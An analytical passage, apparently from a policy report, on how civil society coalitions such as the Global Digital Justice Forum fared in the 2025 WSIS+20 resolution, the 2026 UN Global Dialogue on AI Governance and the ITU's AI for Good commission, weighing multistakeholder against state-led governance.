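Governments nearly failed to agree on a text. According to CircleID's *A Small Light of Hope in a Darkening Political Landscape*, most of the 127 paragraphs were still in brackets, marking disputed text, on 11 December. The diplomats from Kenya and Albania who led the talks then circulated a third revision and hoped that nobody would object. The next day governments challenged 55 paragraphs, and the United States said it could not support the document. A fourth revision followed on 13 December, and four days later the General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote.

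The Forum most clearly got what it wanted on making the IGF permanent, although this was already in the Zero Draft and had wide support. Governments also added "within their respective roles and responsibilities" to the Zero Draft's paragraph on multistakeholder participation. The Forum had asked for more specific wording there, and had requested this phrase in paragraph 3, where governments did not add it. Saudi Arabia also supported the Tunis language on governments' role, so the addition is weak evidence of the Forum's influence.

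Another change went against the Forum. The Zero Draft had described the management of the Internet as including "multilateral, transparent, democratic and multi-stakeholder processes", and had cited paragraph 35 of the Tunis Agenda on the division of roles. The UN General Assembly's resolution instead calls Internet governance "global and multi-stakeholder in nature", and its Internet governance section omits both the word "multilateral" and the reference to paragraph 35. The resolution still reaffirms the Tunis Agenda as a whole, so governments have not given up their claim to decide public policy, but the resolution itself does not mention that claim.

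The resolution adds little to the Zero Draft on enhanced cooperation and omits the standing agenda item. The Zero Draft requested a yearly progress report on WSIS from the Secretary-General, but the resolution requests one every two years, so governments may discuss these matters less often.

Paragraph 101, on dialogue between governments at the IGF, comes closest to a concession. In a draft that the United Nations (2025) circulated on 13 December, the IGF would work on "establishing a segment" for this dialogue, open to all stakeholders. The adopted version drops the segment and refers only to "establishing and facilitating a dialogue among Governments". A segment would presumably have had its own place in the IGF's programme, whereas a dialogue could take almost any form. The Group of 77 and China told the Assembly that it regretted the weaker wording. APC complained instead that the call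 for governments to take part seemed to cover only developing countries, when the IGF needed all governments "on an equal footing".

Even the stronger version would not have met the Forum's demand, because it would have put the governments' discussion inside the IGF. Iran made this point at the adoption session, saying the resolution treated the IGF as a substitute for enhanced cooperation rather than a complement to it. The Forum had tried to add almost exactly this distinction to paragraph 108.

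The Forum's economic proposals fared similarly. It had asked for a global task force on financing, with member states and public finance experts, to help make the biggest digital companies pay for infrastructure in poorer countries. Governments instead agreed to an internal UN task force, which will assess gaps and report in 2027. APC, which had held an event on financing with the Forum and IT for Change two days before the adoption, was disappointed that the task force would not explicitly include member states or financial institutions. On human rights, the resolution calls on companies to apply the Guiding Principles, an approach the Forum had already judged a failure.

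### Other voices from the Global South

Many civil society groups in the Global South supported the model that the Forum criticises. In Global South Actors' *WSIS+20 Zero Draft Comments*, 22 organisations praised the draft for promoting multistakeholderism and a permanent IGF. They included Data Privacy Brasil, Research ICT Africa, India's Internet Freedom Foundation and the Paradigm Initiative, whose 'Gbenga Sesan sits on the IGF Leadership Panel.

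These groups share much of the Forum's economic programme. They wanted developing countries and Indigenous peoples to have decision-making power over data that affects them, and they warned that trade agreements could conflict with data protection laws. They disagree with the Forum about institutions. They asked that the IGF have "a central and coordinating role" among global digital governance processes and act as a bridge to negotiations between states. The Forum wanted the IGF to remain a place for discussion, alongside a separate process for governments. If the IGF coordinated the other processes, companies taking part in it might gain some influence over those negotiations, which the Forum fears.

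The Global South Actors do not represent the whole region any more than the Forum does, but their comments make it hard to argue that support for multistakeholder governance comes only from rich countries and large companies. The groups also had a practical reason to support it, since an organisation whose own government ignores it can speak at the IGF but has no seat when states negotiate.

Government leadership also has support outside authoritarian states. India welcomed the permanent IGF and insisted on "the primary role of states" in global decision-making, which is fairly close to the Forum's position. It complained that more transparent talks could have made the text clearer on this point.

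### Governments that resist human rights language

The adoption session also showed the main risk of leaving decisions to states. Like the Forum, Iran supported enhanced cooperation and wanted clearly defined responsibilities for large technology companies. Iran then dissociated itself from the resolution's human rights section and said it was not committed to paragraph 76, which calls on states to refrain from Internet shutdowns. The Forum had asked the UN human rights office to monitor shutdowns routinely.

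Saudi Arabia supported the Tunis language on governments' role but had reservations about three paragraphs that mention gender-based violence or reproductive health. It also objected to the term "community networks" because it had no internationally agreed definition. The Forum regards community-run connections as an important way to get people online. Russia opposed a wider digital role for the UN human rights office.

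Earlier the same day, states voted 81 to 77 to delete references to sexual orientation and gender identity from a separate resolution on disability, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Amended Third Committee Text*. A vote earlier that week had ended in a 74-74 tie. A narrow majority of governments can therefore weaken protections that civil society groups consider basic.

In the WSIS review, however, the human rights section and the paragraph on shutdowns both stayed in the text, and the governments that objected could only put their reservations on record. Global Partners Digital (2025) welcomed the commitment to human rights in a text that states had negotiated. The need for consensus limited what the Forum could win, but it may also have prevented a repeat of the disability vote.

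The Forum responds to this objection by saying that it opposes abuse by states and companies alike. In its October comments, it wanted multistakeholder participation to let civil society hold both to account. The Johannesburg Communiqué proposes a "new global digital constitutionalism", a democratic order with protections for individual and collective freedoms. These aims are sensible, but they don't settle who would enforce the protections against governments if governments had the final say. A right to be consulted would help only if governments had to give some consideration to what they heard.

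Defenders of open participation could also point to how the talks ended. India, Israel, Iran and the Group of 77 and China all complained that the last phase lacked transparency, even though they had seats in the negotiation. Global Partners Digital argued that legitimacy in digital governance has to be built through inclusive processes and credible expertise. A closed final round between states has neither, regardless of their formal right to decide.

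### The American objection

The United States supported the multistakeholder model but rejected much of the resolution. It told the Assembly that it had "serious reservations" about international organisations setting a standard that "legitimizes international governance of the Internet". In particular, it opposed references to the Global Digital Compact and the new scientific panel on AI. It did not call a vote but dissociated itself from all the language it disagreed with.

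The United States' objections went well beyond Internet governance. It criticised the resolution for advancing "divisive social themes", including gender, climate change and the right to development, and said that references to disinformation and hate speech threatened free expression. Governments that want more state control of the Internet are therefore not the only ones that resist this kind of language. This does not help the Forum much, since it suggests that relying on states is risky even when they are among the richest and most powerful.

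This opposition fits Gurumurthy and Chami's account of Washington blocking enhanced cooperation, although the US statement did not name the process. The opposition also gives some support to the Forum's suspicion that Washington favours the multistakeholder model partly because it keeps other governments from making rules for American companies.

The trade association CCIA (2025) welcomed the resolution's support for "core principles of internet governance". Rosas (2025), writing for the Internet Society in *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*, called the decision "a significant victory". CCIA and the US government both prefer multistakeholder governance, which is consistent with the Johannesburg Communiqué, but CCIA praised a resolution that the United States had threatened not to support.

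## The United Nations talks on AI governance

Governments promised in the Global Digital Compact to hold talks on AI at the UN. The General Assembly established these talks by consensus on 26 August 2025 as the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the AI Dialogue), which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Forum made much the same complaint there as it had about the Internet, but some of its proposals on procedure are in some tension with its rejection of the equal-footing model.

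### What the AI Dialogue can do

Every UN member state can take part in the talks, and so can companies, civil society groups, academics and technical experts if they register, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*. Participants discuss AI's social and economic effects, support for countries that lack AI capacity, safety and the compatibility of national rules, and human rights. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate UN body, presents its findings at each session.

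Two diplomats, from El Salvador and Estonia in 2026, chair the AI Dialogue and write a non-binding summary, and the participants do not negotiate a text. This makes the Dialogue much closer to the IGF than to the talks on the Compact or the WSIS review. Its format also gives non-state participants a fair amount of standing. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reports that the organisers wanted one member state and one stakeholder representative to co-chair each thematic discussion.

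Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts total attendance at more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, puts it at more than 4,200. The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

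### The Forum's case on AI

The Global Digital Justice Forum set out its position in a written submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, on 7 May 2026. It argued that "Big AI" crowds out cheaper local projects, and that debates on safety "tend to be dominated by a pro-industry approach" with no binding global baseline. It criticised governments as well as companies, arguing that developing countries feel immense pressure to catch up, so powerful countries can push them into trade and cooperation deals that suit them badly.

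On safety, the Forum wrote that voluntary commitments "have failed", and cited the International AI Safety Report 2026 for rapidly growing evidence of harm. More harm does not by itself prove that the commitments failed, because AI use is also growing and the harm might have been worse without them. The better argument is that a company can abandon a voluntary commitment when it becomes expensive. The Forum wants an independent mechanism to oversee mandatory risk assessments for high-risk systems and audits after release. It also wants governments to take a precautionary approach, acting on a serious risk without waiting for conclusive proof of harm.

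The Forum argued that AI infrastructure in poor countries often carries high risks and low returns, which private investors avoid. It therefore asked for international public financing.

IT for Change spoke on its own behalf at the UN General Assembly in December 2025. Digital Watch reported that the group's speaker described a worker in India who folds hand towels hundreds of times a day with a camera strapped to their head, producing training data for an AI system. The speaker called for an international "AI constitution" and a mechanism for assessing new technology.

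### Speaking time and an advisory group

On 16 April 2026, 32 organisations wrote to the co-chairs about how to run the meeting. Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does not list the Forum as a signatory. IT for Change, APC and Derechos Digitales signed, as did groups much friendlier to multistakeholder governance, such as Global Partners Digital and Data Privacy Brasil. Three weeks later, the Forum cited the letter in its own submission and adopted several of the letter's proposals, in places almost word for word.

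The letter's signatories and the Forum both asked for at least half of "rotating time" to go to non-governmental participants, so they could respond to governments and to each other. Both also proposed that a civil society representative work with the co-chairs, including on the summary. The signatories wanted the UN to publish reports showing where participants agreed and disagreed. The Forum asked for a record of disagreements under each theme, so that the summary would not silence views that challenge "the dominant discourse".

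The Forum went further than the April letter in two ways. It asked for consultations with civil society alone, because larger multistakeholder meetings can drown out some views. It also proposed a multistakeholder advisory group like the IGF's, whereas the letter mentions the IGF's group only as an example of how a liaison might work. CADE's *Civil society submission calls for rights-based approach in global AI governance dialogue* describes an earlier submission in which the Forum made the same proposal.

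The request for speaking time is compatible with the Forum's view that companies may speak and advise but should not share governments' authority, because extra speaking time at a meeting that makes no decisions gives nobody authority. But the "non-governmental" half of the time is also open to companies, and neither text reserves any of it for civil society, so well-staffed companies could take much of it. Consultations reserved for civil society would partly solve this problem.

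The advisory group that the Forum proposed is harder to reconcile with its position. The IGF's group only plans a programme, but the Forum's would let "all stakeholder constituencies" weigh in on "the key outcomes". This is close to the high-level body that several future Forum members opposed in 2021. The Forum could reply that two diplomats would still write the summary, but it does not explain how it would stop companies from dominating the group.

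Several Forum members, including IT for Change and APC, had earlier called for the exclusion of industry-backed actors when the UN asked for views on the terms of reference for the scientific panel and the AI Dialogue, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*. The Forum did not repeat that demand in May 2026.

### The July 2026 joint statement

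On 3 July, three days before the session opened, the Forum issued a joint statement with the Global South Alliance, another civil society coalition. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* gives their sizes as 45 and 26 organisations. The full text appears in CIPESA's *Joint Statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), and it makes five demands:

- End "AI extractivism", the coalitions' term for an industry that takes labour, minerals, energy and water from the Global South and leaves it with little say. Developers would have to follow the precautionary principle.
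- Apply common but differentiated responsibilities to international cooperation on AI.
- Hold companies accountable through a binding UN treaty on transnational corporations, and suspend the sale and use of high-risk systems such as remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons.
- Let countries set rules for cross-border data flows that suit their own development, and give communities a say in how others use their data.
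- Build a public computing facility, a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund jointly.

Common but differentiated responsibilities is a principle from environmental law under which all states share a duty to deal with a common problem, but those that caused more of the harm or have more means must do more. The Forum wanted this principle to be the "ground norm" of AI governance. The joint statement applies it mainly to funding, through a call for global commitments to pay for locally led AI infrastructure in the South.

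The principle is harder to apply to AI than to climate change, where past emissions give a rough measure of who owes what. The coalitions don't propose an equivalent measure for AI. It is unclear, for example, whether China would pay or receive money, because the statement lists Chinese companies among those that dominate AI, but China negotiates alongside the Group of 77 as a developing country.

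Under the CERN for AI proposal, a central hub would coordinate a network of research centres and give researchers and innovators from developing countries access to computing power. This could make them less dependent on commercial cloud companies, though the network would probably still have to buy chips from a few dominant suppliers. The statement gives no cost estimate.

### The claim about data centres

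The coalitions write that a handful of US and Chinese companies "control over 90% of global AI data center capacity". *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance, 2026), a summary published by APC, repeats the figure. Neither version gives a source.

Third World Network, a Forum member, supported the general point with a different number. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, cites an analysis by the think tank RAND of visits to the websites of major language models in August 2025. US models received about 93% of visits and Chinese models about 6%. The combined share is well over 90%, but it measures where people go to use AI rather than who owns the data centres. A Chinese company could have enormous capacity at home and still attract few visits from abroad.

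The claim also depends on what the coalitions mean by "control", which could mean owning a data centre, operating it or renting most of its chips. A weaker version of the claim has better support. G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel found AI models, data, expertise and computing infrastructure to be "highly concentrated". The coalitions are probably right that a few companies dominate, but the 90% figure remains unsupported.

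Even if the figure is accurate, multistakeholder governance may not have caused the concentration. The coalitions themselves attribute the concentration to capital, chip manufacturing and cloud infrastructure, which would give companies plenty of bargaining power in talks between states too.

### What came out of Geneva

UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs found: AI's promise for development must be weighed against its risks; divides in computing, data and skills persist; human rights and children need protection; and no government or company can govern AI alone.

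On 31 July, five civil society coalitions, including the Forum and the Global South Alliance, issued their own account and recommendations in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). The report appears to be the Forum's latest joint text on the AI Dialogue. The table compares both documents with the July demands.

| Demand in the joint statement | Co-chairs' areas of convergence | Civil society report |
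|---|---|---|
| Precautionary principle | Weigh opportunities against risks | Precautionary approach, with mandatory impact assessments |
| Common but differentiated responsibilities | More investment and cooperation, but no differentiated duties | Notes that developing countries bear disproportionate costs, but does not name the principle |
| Binding corporate accountability | Consider human rights throughout the AI life cycle | Binding accountability standards and bans or moratoria on some uses, but no UN treaty on corporations |
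| Fairer data governance | Recognise the divide in data | Community control of data, partly in the joint statement's own words |
| Public computing facility | Recognise the divide in computing power | No shared facility |

The Forum got its views on precaution and accountability into the wider civil society report, but not its two most distinctive economic demands. The other three coalitions may not have supported those demands, or the drafters may have included only what had come up in Geneva.

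The co-chairs adopted none of the binding measures, but this is weak evidence of corporate capture, because they had no power to impose obligations and were looking for points on which nearly everyone agreed. According to Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, civil society sent the largest share of the written submissions during the preparations, and over half came from Asia and Africa. It seems to have had less chance to debate with governments in person. The five coalitions complained that opportunities for direct engagement "remained limited", which suggests that the request for real-time exchange was not fully met.

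The positions of states explain much of the result. When governments completed the WSIS review in December 2025, the Group of 77 and China regretted that the text did not mention common but differentiated responsibilities, arguing that the omission weakened the text on development and overlooked unequal resources. The group's own statement in July 2026 did not mention the principle either. It asked for "innovative voluntary financing options", which would leave rich countries free to decide what to pay. One statement does not prove that the group has given up the principle, but the governments most likely to press for it in Geneva did not. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) was bolder, calling for a Global Fund on AI and mandatory technology transfer.

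The Group of 77 and China also said that member states "must remain at the centre of this process", as the Forum would want. But EJIL: Talk! notes that the group's statement does not mention human rights. Uruguay, which delivered that statement, did refer to human rights law in its own. The Forum had called for human rights bodies to monitor AI systems after release, so the states closest to its view of who should make decisions offered little support for its policies. The legal scholars found that access to technology was the only recurring theme on which states might agree to commitments.

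The United States is a more fundamental obstacle. It objected even to mentions of the UN's scientific panel, which is advisory, and told the December session that it opposed what it saw as bureaucratic approaches to governing AI. It is therefore very unlikely to accept a treaty that binds its largest companies.

### The ITU's AI commission

The same week in Geneva, another UN body gave company executives a much more prominent role. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, held the first meeting of its AI for Good Global Commission. The commission's co-chairs are Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the US software company Salesforce, according to IT Edge News' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary General*. ITU head Doreen Bogdan-Martin is vice-chair.

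Compare the Cloud's *ITU and Salesforce unite 44 world leaders in new AI commission* reports that the commission has 44 founding members. They include the presidents of Estonia and Iceland, ministers from Singapore and Nigeria, and the chief executives of Qualcomm, Vodafone, Reliance Industries and the AI developer Cohere. The ITU wants the commission to help close gaps in infrastructure and skills, and to secure "public-private commitments" for using AI on global problems. The commission is modelled on the Broadband Commission, which the ITU has run with UNESCO for more than 15 years.

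The commission, co-chaired by a president and a chief executive, looks more like the equal-footing model than anything in the AI Dialogue does. It cannot make law, but the ITU says the Broadband Commission has "shaped policy debates", and the Forum's members feared that kind of influence from the high-level body in 2021.

On 9 July, more than 45 organisations and experts objected, according to ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026). ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* said that civil society and academia seemed to have no meaningful representation among the commission's members or in its governance. It asked for independent participation in the commission, and for the ITU to explain how the commission relates to the AI Dialogue and the scientific panel. It called governments and industry "indispensable participants" and did not ask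 for companies to leave.

The Forum did not sign the letter, though IT for Change, APC and Derechos Digitales did. So did Konstantinos Komaitis and David Kaye, who had both warned in 2024 about too much UN or state control of the Internet. The letter defends the multistakeholder model as a principle that WSIS established, which is odd for IT for Change to endorse. It may have been easier to sign because it describes everyone as taking part "as per their respective roles and responsibilities". Even so, IT for Change had rejected the high-level body outright, whereas in this letter it asked for civil society to have a place.

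### The case for including AI companies

On the first day of the AI Dialogue, business groups argued that companies bring expertise, infrastructure, technical capabilities and investment that governments need. Their *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), published by AfICTA, an African technology industry alliance, called for public-private partnerships "at the centre" of efforts to spread AI, and for flexible rules with "market-driven standards".

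The argument about expertise is stronger for AI than it was for the Internet. Engineers develop Internet protocols in the open, so a government can find independent people who understand them. But much of the relevant knowledge about the most advanced AI systems stays inside the companies that train them. Those companies are also the only ones that can change how a model behaves or withdraw it from all their customers. Officials who write rules without consulting them could easily require a test that doesn't work or miss a risk that the developers already know about.

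Some civil society groups accept a version of this. A network that promotes multistakeholder participation in AI governance proposed, in a submission published by CCG Delhi, that companies share technical expertise and methods of assessing risk while committing to transparency and accountability. At the AI Dialogue, APC (2026) said that global digital cooperation had succeeded when governments, civil society, technical experts and companies worked together.

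The Forum answers that governments can require companies to share what they know. Mandatory assessments and audits would give regulators the information without giving companies a share in the decision, which answers the argument about expertise fairly well. The Forum also has a reasonable reply on investment. The business groups themselves asked for public money to close infrastructure gaps in developing countries, which suggests that private investment will not be enough.

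The argument about control is more difficult. Auditors need access to the systems, and if US and Chinese companies dominate as thoroughly as the Forum believes, most of that access depends on their governments. The Forum's submission does not explain how an international mechanism would gain access without those governments' cooperation, or where it would find enough qualified auditors independent of the industry.
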